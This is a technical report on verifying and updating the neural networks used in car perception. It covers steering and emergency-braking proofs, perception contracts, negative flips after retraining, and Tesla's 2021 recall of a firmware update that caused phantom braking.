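They trained two networks for a highway, with 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and two for an urban main road, with 50,944 and 101,888. On each road, the smaller network learned only from clear images and the larger one from all four conditions. The car drove at 32 km/h and had 0.67 metres to spare on either side. They calculated that a steering error of 0.84 degrees would use up this margin in 1.85 seconds. They chose 1.85 seconds to fit the highway laps, so the 0.84-degree safety limit depends on test drives.

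At each position, the verifier computed how far the weather could move the steering from the same network's output in clear conditions. The average deviation over the lap had to stay within 0.84 degrees. The urban route had 133 positions, so testing ten weather strengths at each would have meant 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier covered every strength in a few minutes on one graphics processor. It split the range of strengths into 16 parts at each position. With four parts, one of the computed limits was 7 per cent above the tolerance.

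The researchers also drove three laps with each network in each condition.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| Urban, clear images only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
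| Urban, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

The proofs and the laps agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no network left its lane in a condition for which it had a proof. The match is less close than it looks, because the urban network used its entire 0.67-metre margin on the road in low sun, for which it had a proof, but stayed within 0.30 metres of the lane centre at night, for which it had none.

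This disagreement arises because the proof must cover strengths that change from one position to the next, whereas each lap used one strength throughout. Ghalan and colleagues found specific sequences of strengths that pushed the average error to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so the verifier correctly returned no proof in either case. Real fog is patchy too, but it is unlikely to follow the worst possible pattern at 133 positions in a row.

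Some weaknesses appeared only at intermediate strengths of fog or low sun. For the urban network trained on clear images, the average steering error was 69 per cent of the tolerance in full fog and 37 per cent in full low sun, so the network would have passed if tested only at full strength. But the error reached 101 per cent of the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41 and 187 per cent at a low-sun strength of 0.60.

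Ghalan and colleagues believe that this explains why the car left its lane in both conditions, but the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. The verifier correctly rejected the network, but the weakness it found probably did not cause the car to leave its lane. The calculation used images from fixed positions along the route, so it did not cover the views from a car that had started to drift. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, which the researchers plan to test next. These blends may not match any real weather. The blend halfway between day and night, for example, combines daylight with the glow of headlights, which is not what dusk looks like.

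Averaging the steering error over the lap is another weakness. An error of ten times the tolerance at three positions in a row could take the car out of its lane, but it would raise the average over 133 positions by less than a quarter of the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

### Emergency braking with generated images

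Another study from September 2026, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), tested its own verifier, CLIPPER, on an emergency braking benchmark that Cai, Fan and Bak published in 2025. In the benchmark, a car approaches a stopped obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, a network receives a camera image and the car's speed and outputs how hard to brake. The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle.

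A generative network replaces the camera. It receives the distance and four other numbers, and produces a picture of the obstacle at that distance. The four numbers, which stay between −0.01 and 0.01 and can change at every step, vary the picture slightly. Because the generator is itself a neural network, the verifier can connect it to the braking network and treat the two as one. The pixels then become internal values, and the combined network has only a few inputs.

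The verifier also has to follow the car over many steps. The simplest way is to compute the ranges of possible distances and speeds after one step, then start the next step from every combination of the two. This ignores the connection between distance and speed, so it may include a car that is both the nearest and the fastest, even if every car that got that near had already braked hard. These errors build up from step to step. CLIPPER can reduce them by carrying its formulas through several steps at once, which takes more computing.

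Cai and colleagues had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. They settled 6,132 cells, either by finding a crash in simulation or by proving that none could happen. Their method could connect at most three steps, or 0.15 seconds of driving, and left 3,868 cells open. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. The other 2,752, more than a quarter of the range, remain undecided after 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

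In 1,105 of the 1,116 cells, drag would stop the car in time even if the network never braked. Only the other 11 required an analysis of the network.

CLIPPER is much faster when the network doesn't process images. It proved in half a second that a cruise-control network keeps a safe distance for five seconds behind a car that brakes abruptly. That network has five layers of 20 neurons and, like the one in the KeYmaera X study, receives distances and speeds as numbers.

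The braking proofs that do depend on the network hold only for pictures that the generator can produce. At any given distance, these are small variations on one view. An image of an obstacle in another colour, or one taken through a dirty lens, may fall outside this set, in which case the proof does not apply. To extend the proof to a real car, someone would have to show that every image the camera might record has the same effect on the network as some generated picture. Nobody can specify all the images a camera might record.

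Generated images must affect the network the way the simulator's images do, as well as look like them. Ghalan and colleagues first tried to create fog with a standard formula from optics, and the results looked fairly similar to the simulator's own fog. But their network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog, so they had to abandon the formula.

### Proofs that assume a limit on errors

Engineers can avoid analysing the network by assuming that its errors stay within a bound and proving that the rest of the car is safe if they do. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, so a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit.

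A perception contract sets a bound on the network's output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* requires the contract to meet two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance means the network's output always stays within the bound. Correctness means the car stays safe no matter which output within the bound the controller receives.

Correctness may need only a safety margin like the one for ordinary measurement errors. If the perceived distance can exceed the true distance by at most 10 per cent, a car that needs 33 metres to stop must start braking when the perceived distance is 36.3 metres. Conformance is much harder to establish because it covers every image the camera might record, and in practice developers check it on a sample.

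*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which perception errors had made a car unsafe. A correction based on contracts kept the car safe in 33 of them and made the corrected drives only 2.8 per cent longer on average. The researchers think the other 12 may have failed because the contracts, which they had learned from data, did not fully match the network's errors. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports 100 per cent safety in a test with a small racing car, compared with 93 per cent for an earlier method, but its guarantee also requires a valid error bound.

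A bound that is valid in one condition may be wrong in another. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) studied a network that estimates an aircraft's heading on a taxiway. The network was right for 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. They therefore measured its errors separately in each condition and calculated the risk for any sequence of conditions. The method still requires an expert to list the conditions in advance and supply representative images of each.

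*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises some earlier work for measuring how well a bound fits the data without guaranteeing how often it will hold. It uses conformal prediction, which provides that guarantee. For example, suppose a developer measures the network's error on 99 images and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The error on the next image has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th on the list. This works for any network, however large, but only if the next image comes from the same conditions as the first 99. It also allows one error in twenty to exceed the bound, so it isn't enough for a proof that requires the bound to hold at every moment.

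*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* puts limits on how often the network detects an obstacle instead of on the size of its errors. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into short ranges.
2. Count how often the network detects the obstacle in each range, and compute a confidence interval for the true rate.
3. Widen each interval, because the rate also changes within a range.
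4. Calculate the lowest and highest probability of a collision that these intervals allow.

The researchers tried this in a simulator with the object detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 images during 500 approaches to a parked car, then ran 500 separate braking tests from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these, or 66 per cent. For every width of distance range they tried, the calculated limits contained the interval they had estimated from these tests. The limits from an earlier method without confidence intervals never did.

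The proof assumes that step 3 widens the intervals enough. The researchers estimate the widening from a smooth curve fitted to the detection data and report that the assumption largely held in their experiments. Like SMIRK's test images, the 181,000 images are not independent. They come from only 500 approaches, all to the same red Toyota Prius, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

These methods all get their error bounds from data, so none of them proves a bound for everything a camera might see, and the rule of three and the other limits of testing still apply. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) has the same limits but adds a separate check of whether the error model fits the place where the system will operate. A contract is still useful because it specifies exactly what to measure. In the braking example, developers need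 to measure how often the perceived distance is more than 10 per cent too long, which is much easier to test than whether the whole car is safe.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers compare their programs in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 13 programs and 3,618 problems. For each problem, a program has to determine within a time limit whether a given network meets a given requirement. The networks vary greatly in size.

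| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Other standard image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072–9,408 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generated images of an obstacle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 |

The programs do not solve all of these problems, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. For example, some of the VGG16 problems let only one pixel change. The networks for generated obstacle images have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs (the distance and four numbers for appearance), much like CLIPPER's benchmark.

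Transformers, a newer type of network that many modern vision systems use, are particularly hard to verify. The transformer problems proposed for verification use networks cut down to two or three layers, which classify only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. In these problems, each pixel may change by just one step of brightness.

By comparison, the pedestrian detector in SMIRK has about 7.5 million weights and 1.1 million inputs. A verifier might prove that the detector withstands a small change to one image. Nobody can prove that it finds pedestrians in general, because nobody can specify which images the proof must cover. Better software will not remove that obstacle, although it may soon raise the size limits. Second place in 2026 went to a new program that two researchers had created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

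Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round their results. Ladner and colleagues found that this rounding can change the verdict in borderline cases, so they checked all reported failures with one fixed version of the software. A carmaker whose proof holds by only a tiny margin would have to confirm that it still holds on the car's processor.

### What retraining does to a proof

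Bound propagation uses the network's exact weights, so a proof applies only to the version that the verifier analysed. Suppose a developer retrains the tiny fog network and its last line becomes

score = 0.8 − 1.2*a* + 1.0*b*

The score is still 0.8 in clear air and 0.6 in thick fog, so the new network passes the same two tests. But at a fog strength of 0.5 the score is now 0.2, and the software no longer reports the pedestrian. The old proof does not rule this out, because it relied on the old weights, 0.6 and 0.4.

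The developer therefore has to run the verifier again after every retraining. Verification took minutes for the steering networks, but it could take days for a problem like CLIPPER's braking benchmark. One of the programs in the competition can analyse ranges of weights, so a developer could prove in advance that very small changes are safe. But ordinary retraining may well change the weights by more than such a proof allows.

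A new proof may also fail, because the same training method may not produce another network with the same properties. Ghalan and colleagues trained another 16 networks for the urban road, in two sizes and from eight random starting points. None passed a driving test stricter than the original, and every network that got as far as the fog failed there.

If the perception network is updated but the controller and the perception contract stay the same, the proof that the car is safe within the error bound remains valid. The developer only has to measure whether the new network stays within that bound, and can start by running it on the recorded images from the previous version. With a conservative perception model, the developer has to measure the detection rates again and recalculate the collision risk.

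## How an update causes regressions in rules and in retrained networks

An update to a braking rule changes the car's behaviour only where the old and new rules give different results, and an engineer can list those cases before testing. Retraining a perception network can change its output for any image, including images unrelated to the reason for the update. Developers can count these changes on test images and make them rarer with special training methods, but cannot rule them out.

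### What a lower time limit changes

Suppose a carmaker lowers the time limit *T* from 1.6 to 1.4 seconds to reduce phantom braking. By the envelope formula, with the usual delay of 0.4 seconds, the highest closing speed from which the car can stop on a dry road falls from 19.2 to 16 metres per second (69 to 58 km/h). A car approaching at 19.2 metres per second used to stop just in time but now hits the object at about 7.8 metres per second (28 km/h).

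The two rules give different results only when the time to collision is between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds. About 25,000 of the 500,000 combinations of distance and closing speed that the example radar can report fall in this range. In each, the car brakes under the old rule but not yet under the new one. So, given the same measurements, the update can make the car brake too late, but it cannot cause a new false activation.

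### Tracing the effects of a code change

Change-impact analysis is the search for everything in a program that a change could affect. An engineer starts from the changed line and finds every piece of code that uses its result, then every piece that uses those results, and so on. Software tools do much of this automatically. For example, the code may set the driver warning at *T* plus 0.8 seconds before the collision. If an update lowers *T* from 1.6 to 1.4 seconds, the warning moves from 2.4 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, although nobody edited the warning code.

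The engineer then repeats the old tests on the new version, which is called regression testing. Repeating all of them can take days, so many teams run only a selection. A tool records which lines of code each test runs and, after a change, picks the tests that run a changed line. If 300 of 20,000 tests run a changed line, the other 19,700 should give the same results as before, because they run the same instructions on the same data.

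A selected test can fail because the update deliberately changed the behaviour it checks. With an object 30 metres ahead and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds, so a test written for the old limit fails if the updated system does not brake. The engineer has to decide whether the failure is a regression or an intended result of the update, and change the test's expected result if it was intended.

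### How unchanged code can behave differently

Test selection fails when a change affects the braking code through something other than the program's variables. Suppose an update adds a camera function to the processor that also runs the braking code. The two programs compete for memory, which raises the longest delay before braking from 0.4 to 0.45 seconds. With *T* at 1.6 seconds, the highest safe closing speed on the dry road drops from 19.2 to 18.4 metres per second. The tool selects none of the braking code's tests because no line of that code has changed.

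A change to sensor software can have a similar effect. Suppose the braking code waits until an object has appeared in six consecutive scans, and nobody has documented that this threshold is right only for 20 scans per second. At that rate, a false object that lasts a quarter of a second appears in about five scans, and the car ignores it. If an update raises the rate to 30 scans per second, the same false object appears in seven or eight scans, and the car brakes.

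Changes to units or reference points cause the same kind of trouble. If new radar software measures distance from the sensor instead of from the bumper, which is half a metre in front of it, every distance is half a metre too long.

Engineers can guard against such problems by writing down the rate, units and longest delay of every signal, and by reserving processor time for the braking code. These measures work because a braking rule depends on few enough things to list in full, although someone may forget one.

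### Why retraining moves decisions everywhere

A very small model shows what happens in retraining. Suppose it scores each object by two properties between 0 and 1, how upright its shape is (*u*) and how strongly it contrasts with the background (*k*). It reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.5. The old version uses

score = 0.5*u* + 0.5*k*

It misses a standing person in dark clothes, with *u* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.1, because the score is only 0.45. The developers add images of such people and retrain the model, which now uses

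score = 0.7*u* + 0.3*k*

The person in dark clothes scores 0.59, so the update has worked. But a crouching person in a bright jacket, with *u* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.9, drops from 0.55 to 0.41, and the new version misses them. Nobody intended this change, but it happened because both scores are calculated with the same two weights.

A real network has millions of weights, and most of them affect the scores of many images. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all the training images. This does not require the network to keep its earlier answer for any particular image, and many sets of weights give nearly the same average error but produce errors on different images.

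Even retraining the same network on the same data changes some of its answers. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of a large image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right for 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they gave different answers for 10.4 per cent of them. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that repeated runs disagree most on images that a network gets wrong, but also disagree on some that it gets right.

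A new architecture (a different arrangement of layers) has no weights that correspond to the old ones, so developers can't carry any over. Adding categories also causes regressions, because the new categories compete with the old ones. *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection* (2026) shows a detector that missed many oranges after its developers taught it new categories, including apples and bananas. A car's detector could start missing pedestrians in the same way after learning to recognise people on electric scooters.

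### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate to measure how common this is:

negative flip rate = number of negative flips / number of test cases

Suppose developers test both versions on the same 10,000 images. The old version makes 500 errors and the new one makes 400. The new version corrects 300 of the old errors but makes 200 new ones, so the negative flip rate is 200/10,000, or 2 per cent. The error rate falls by only one percentage point, from 5 to 4 per cent.

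Another update could have reached the same 400 errors by fixing 100 and adding none. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one breaks three cases in ten and the other breaks only one. The difference matters for safety because the old version's tests and road record are evidence about the cases it handled well, and that evidence no longer applies to a case after a negative flip.

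Researchers calculate the regression rate using different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 200/9,500, or 2.1 per cent, in this example. If the old model had been right only half the time, their rate would be twice the original rate, which divides by all cases.

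Yan and colleagues also compare the number of negative flips with the number expected if the two versions made their errors independently. In that case, the new version's 4 per cent error rate would apply to the 9,500 images that the old one got right, giving 380 negative flips. The actual number was 200, or 53 per cent of that.

### Testing whether a subset got worse

Suppose the 10,000 images include a subset of pedestrians at night, in which the new version fixed 10 errors and made 30 new ones. The new version makes 100 fewer errors overall but 20 more in this subset. A paired test helps to decide whether such differences could be due to chance.

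The test uses only the images that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error, like a coin toss. Overall there are 500 such images, with 300 fixes and 200 new errors. Tossing a fair coin 500 times would give a split at least this uneven about once in 100,000 attempts, so the new version is almost certainly better on average. The night subset has 40 such images, with 10 fixes and 30 new errors. Tossing a fair coin 40 times would give a split at least this uneven about once in 450 attempts, so the new version is probably worse at detecting pedestrians at night.

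The second conclusion is weaker if the developers looked through many subsets to find the one that got worse. With 50 independent subsets and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one would look this bad is about 10 per cent. The developers can avoid this problem by choosing the important subsets before the test, or by checking the suspicious subset on new images.

Small subsets have the opposite problem. Suppose an update makes five new errors on wheelchair users and fixes none. Five tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way once in 16 attempts, on average. Most researchers would not accept that as proof of a difference, but it doesn't prove the update is safe either, so an engineer should look at all five images.

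As with the rule of three, the images must be independent. *MOVER* (2026), a study of driving software, compares two models that had 29 and 18 collisions in 15,357 checks of their planned movements. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 14 per cent of the time. According to the study, the evidence is even weaker than that figure suggests, because consecutive observations come from the same scene and a single observation can produce several collisions. The night subset could have the same problem. If its 40 changed images came from four videos, with ten images each, then one video improved and three got worse, which could easily be chance.

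### Measured flip rates

Yan and colleagues measured flip rates on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for several kinds of update.

| Update | Error rate before | Error rate after | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Larger network of similar design | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Larger network of different design | 30.24% | 22.86% | 4.03% |
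| Twice as many training images | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice as many categories | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

The larger network of similar design corrected errors on about 9.3 per cent of the images and introduced new ones, called negative flips, on 4.9 per cent, or roughly one new error for every two corrected. These networks are now old and have high error rates. A modern pedestrian detector makes fewer errors, so it should also have fewer negative flips, because every negative flip is an error by the new version.

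Negative flips still appear in recent measurements. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) doubled the number of categories and found flip rates of 9.15 per cent on ImageNet and 14.04 per cent on a smaller collection. A vision transformer still had a flip rate of 7.08 per cent when they retrained only its last layer.

Updates to language models also cause regressions. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within four families of models released between 2023 and 2025. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of those that its predecessor had solved.

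More training data does not always reduce flips. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, retrained a network in rounds, adding labelled images each time. Accuracy rose throughout. The flip rate fell on a dataset with 10 categories but rose on one with 100, and it also rose when some categories had far fewer training images than others. Driving data are unbalanced in this way because cameras record many more walking adults than people in wheelchairs.

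Developers would save a lot of work if they could predict which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs, and found that none worked best for every task and update. Yan and colleagues found that images flipped more often when networks were uncertain about them, but uncertainty did not clearly separate the images that flipped from the rest. Testing only the uncertain cases would therefore miss some flips.

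Part of a measured flip rate can come from the test software. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a video model 506 tests. In each test, the model had to choose which of two videos was physically possible. They ran each test at four settings for how much video the model used. When they changed only the scoring program, 114 tests passed at fewer settings than before and 100 passed at more.

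Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points after this change, even though the number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226. This happened because more tests ended in a two-to-two tie, and the accuracy calculation excluded ties. A developer who compares two perception networks should therefore run both with the same version of the test software and count the undecided cases.

### Object detection and driving

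Almost all published flip rates are for classification, in which a model chooses one label for a whole image or text. Few cover object detection or driving, partly because flips are harder to define there. The tester has to match objects between two sets of boxes and choose a confidence limit. With SMIRK's limit of 0.448, for example, a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.46 to 0.44 counts as a flip even though the network has hardly changed. A new box around an empty patch of road is also an error, but it matches no labelled object.

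An update that makes the network miss an object in a single image may not affect emergency braking if the tracker can follow the object until the next detection. A more useful test would replay recorded emergencies with the old and new versions and count those in which only the old one brakes in time. Carmakers can do this with their own recordings, but they rarely publish the results.

Research on detectors mostly reports averages. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors with three seeds each, and average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, typically varied by only 0.06 to 0.15 points between seeds. Detectors with such similar scores may still have found different objects. The two runs in the first row of the table above had nearly equal averages, but more than 6 per cent of the images flipped from right to wrong.

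Retraining a network can also make it a worse backup for another sensor, even if it makes fewer errors overall. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) considers a car that measures distance with both a camera and a lidar, where retraining improves the camera's object recognition. Suppose the old camera network misses 20 of 1,000 obstacles and the lidar misses 10 others, so at least one sensor detects every obstacle. The new network misses only 15, but three of these are among the 10 that the lidar misses, so the car now fails to detect three obstacles.

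In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a perception network passes a set of internal numbers, rather than a list of objects, to a second network that drives. They retrained the perception network from a new random start, with the same data and sensors, and left the driving network unchanged. On a task in which the car had to turn right and merge into dense traffic, the system's score in a simulator fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100.

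The new perception network was nearly as accurate as the old one when tested alone, but it produced different internal numbers for the same scene, and the driving network could not use them. A linear conversion between the two sets of numbers, fitted to 2,048 examples, raised the score to 96.00. When the sensors changed as well, the linear conversion reached only 43.79, and a more flexible one reached 91.19.

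A braking threshold is less exposed to this failure because its inputs have fixed meanings. Twenty metres means the same before and after an update, even if the new network measures it less accurately. Retraining can change what a confidence score means, so a limit such as SMIRK's 0.448 may need a new value each time.

### Training methods that reduce flips

Researchers have tried several ways to make the new network keep the old one's correct answers. The table gives the best-documented results. The rows cover different kinds of update, so the rates cannot be used to rank the methods.

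| Method | Update | Flip rate with ordinary training | Flip rate with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Same image network trained again | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | Same image network trained again | 6.44% | 1.70% |
| Weight interpolation | More training data, three text collections | 3.0–3.4% | 0.8–1.5% |
| Margin-preserving training | Twice as many image categories | 9.15% | 6.0–6.1% |

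**Focal distillation.** Distillation trains one network to imitate another. Yan and colleagues' version concentrates on the cases that the old network got right:

1. Run the old network on every training image, and record its scores and whether its answer was right.
2. Train the new network as usual, but add a penalty for the difference between its scores and the old ones.
3. Multiply this penalty by six wherever the old network was right.

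The smaller penalty on the remaining images also helps reduce flips. Penalising differences only on the images that the old network got right lowered the flip rate to 5.25 per cent at best, while ordinary distillation, with equal weight on every image, lowered it to 3.90 per cent. However, imitating the old network reduces the gain in accuracy, because the old network is usually the weaker one. In the update to the larger network of similar design, focal distillation cut flips from 4.89 to 2.92 per cent but lost about 15 per cent of the improvement in accuracy.

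An **ensemble** is a group of networks whose scores the software averages. Yan and colleagues trained 16 networks for the old version and 16 for the new one, each from a different random start. Averaging helps because it removes much of the randomness of training. Suppose a certain pedestrian scores 0.6 on average across many training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 6 per cent of single networks would score below 0.448 and miss this person. The average of 16 networks has a standard deviation of 0.025, so it would almost never fall that low.

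Averaging does not help if the new design itself is worse at detecting that pedestrian. If its average score is 0.4, about a third of single networks would still detect the person by luck, but an ensemble of 16 would almost always miss them. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to explain why the flip rate between ensembles of the same design keeps falling as networks are added, while the flip rate between ensembles of different designs levels off above zero.

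An ensemble of 16 networks also needs 16 times as much computing for each image as a single network, which is hard to provide in a car that has to react within a fraction of a second. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a single network to imitate an ensemble. The single network needs no more computing to run than an ordinary one, but the developers still have to train the whole ensemble first.

Averaging models trained from different random starts may not keep their answers stable when the training data changes. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) studied models trained on different samples of the same data. Ensembles that differed only in their random starts did not consistently make the answers more stable. Bagging, in which each member learns from a different random selection of the training data, did consistently make them more stable.

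**Weight interpolation.** Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mix the weights of the old and new networks. They first continue training the old network on the old and new data together, which gives the new network. Then they calculate each final weight as

final weight = *α* × old weight + (1 − *α*) × new weight

If *α* is 0.4, an old weight of 0.50 and a new one of 0.60 combine to give 0.56. A higher *α* causes fewer flips but eventually loses the update's improvement, so the developers try several values on validation data and choose the best compromise. They do not need to retrain for each value, and the final network takes no longer to run.

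The method requires the new network to have the same design as the old one and to start from its weights. Schumann and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two networks that had started separately gave poor accuracy. They tested the method only on text. In one of their six experiments, which added a fourth category to a model that sorted news articles into three, it did no better than ordinary retraining.

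Ricci and colleagues designed margin-preserving training for updates that add categories. Adding categories tends to shrink the margin, which is the right category's score minus the highest score among the others. During training, the method adds a bonus to the score of every new category. Suppose an image of a pedestrian scores 5.0 for "pedestrian" and 4.0 for the new category "scooter rider". A bonus of 1.5 raises the "scooter rider" score to 5.5, above the "pedestrian" score, so training has to push the two scores further apart. The developers remove the bonus after training, and the larger margin remains.

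The bonus alone makes the network worse at recognising the new categories. Ricci and colleagues compensate with focal distillation from two teachers, the old network and a second one that they train normally on all categories. This requires an extra training run, and they had to choose a different bonus for each collection of images. One version of their method had a slightly lower overall error rate than ordinary training, and the other had a rate about 1.2 percentage points higher.

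### Why flips remain possible on unseen images

All four methods make flips less likely without forbidding them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to require a flip rate of zero, or below a fixed limit, which its developers then relaxed into an extra distillation term in training. Training can increase the penalty on one image if this reduces the total for the others.

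A network with no flips on any training image could still have some on the road. If a test on new images finds no flips, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the flip rate, and that limit applies only to images like those in the test.

An update can also make a correct answer more fragile. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found images that both versions classified correctly, but that only the new version misclassified after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels. An ordinary flip count leaves out these images. Angioni and colleagues reduced the number of such cases by training on altered images with a penalty like that of focal distillation, but this did not eliminate them either.

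To guarantee that no detection is lost, developers can run the old network alongside the new one and report a pedestrian whenever either finds one. The car then needs computing power for both networks and produces the false detections of both, which could increase phantom braking. Sheng and Lu tried a more selective approach with language models, sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of the three cases they describe, because the old version also repeated errors that the new one had fixed.

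Leaving the network unchanged is the only certain way to avoid flips in either direction. In the example with 10,000 images, that would preserve the 200 correct answers that the update breaks, but also the 300 errors that it fixes.

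## Updates and software faults that reached the brakes

In October 2021, a software update made some Teslas brake when no collision was imminent. Tesla said the update had disrupted communication between two computer chips, and the perception software then reported wrong speeds for other vehicles. Tesla did not blame a changed braking rule or a retrained network.

The details come from a recall report. Manufacturers write these reports and file them with NHTSA, which publishes them. The stated cause of a fault is therefore the company's own account, often only a sentence or two long.

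### Tesla recall 21V-846

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released firmware version 2021.36.5.2 only to cars in the early-access programme for Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that does not make the car autonomous. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), 11,704 cars were running this version, across all four models that Tesla then sold.

The fault could appear when a car woke from Sentry Mode or Summon Standby Mode, in which one of the two chips sleeps to save power. With the new firmware, the chips could lose contact with each other as the car woke. The neural networks that process video on the sleeping chip then ran less consistently than they should have, and sometimes assigned other vehicles a negative velocity. This caused false collision warnings and false AEB activations.

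Customers began reporting the problem on Sunday morning. Some had constant phantom braking even at a safe distance from the car ahead, and the software was described as "almost undrivable", according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off AEB and collision warnings, went back to an earlier software version, or did both. Switching off AEB stopped the false activations but left drivers without automatic braking in an emergency.

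By Sunday evening, Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault reliably, had found its cause and had written a corrected version. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Installing it turned AEB back on. Tesla decided on a formal recall on Tuesday. When it filed the report on Friday, all but 17 of the cars had the corrected version.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It counted all 11,704 cars as defective because they all had the faulty firmware, but did not report how many had braked unnecessarily.

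Claims Journal quotes a message from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that such problems were "to be expected with beta software". The owners had agreed to try an experimental driving feature, but the experiment also put at risk AEB, a standard safety function that runs even when that feature is off.

### How a wrong speed triggers an unchanged rule

Tesla has not published its braking rule or the speeds involved, so the numbers in this example are invented. A car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 50 metres behind another car moving at the same speed. The closing speed is zero, so there is no reason to brake.

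Now suppose the perception software reports the speed of the car ahead as −5 metres per second, as if it were reversing towards the car behind. The closing speed becomes 25 − (−5) = 30 metres per second. With the usual delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car would need 68.25 metres to stop. The gap is only 50 metres, so a rule that compares the gap with the stopping distance applies the brakes.

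| Reported speed of car ahead (m/s) | Closing speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) | Brakes at a gap of 50 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (correct) | 0 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 15 | 20.1 | No |
| 0 | 25 | 49.1 | No |
| −5 | 30 | 68.25 | Yes |

In this example, the car brakes only if the speed is wrong by more than 25 metres per second. Even if the software reported the car ahead as parked, the rule would narrowly fail to trigger. A rule with a time limit of 1.6 seconds would be slightly less sensitive and would not brake at the calculated time to collision of about 1.67 seconds. It would brake at any gap below 48 metres, and either rule would still meet its specification.

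Tesla may measure velocity relative to its own car rather than to the road. A negative value could then just mean that the gap is shrinking. Either way, the braking rule would receive a closing speed that was too high.

Tesla did not explain how irregular processing produced wrong speeds, but one plausible explanation is that the network skipped images needed to smooth out errors. A camera system can estimate speed by comparing an object's distance in successive images. At 20 images per second, the images are 0.05 seconds apart, so a distance error of 1.5 metres in one image (3 per cent of 50 metres) changes the calculated closing speed by 1.5/0.05 = 30 metres per second. Software normally smooths out such errors by using many images, but this works less well if some are skipped.

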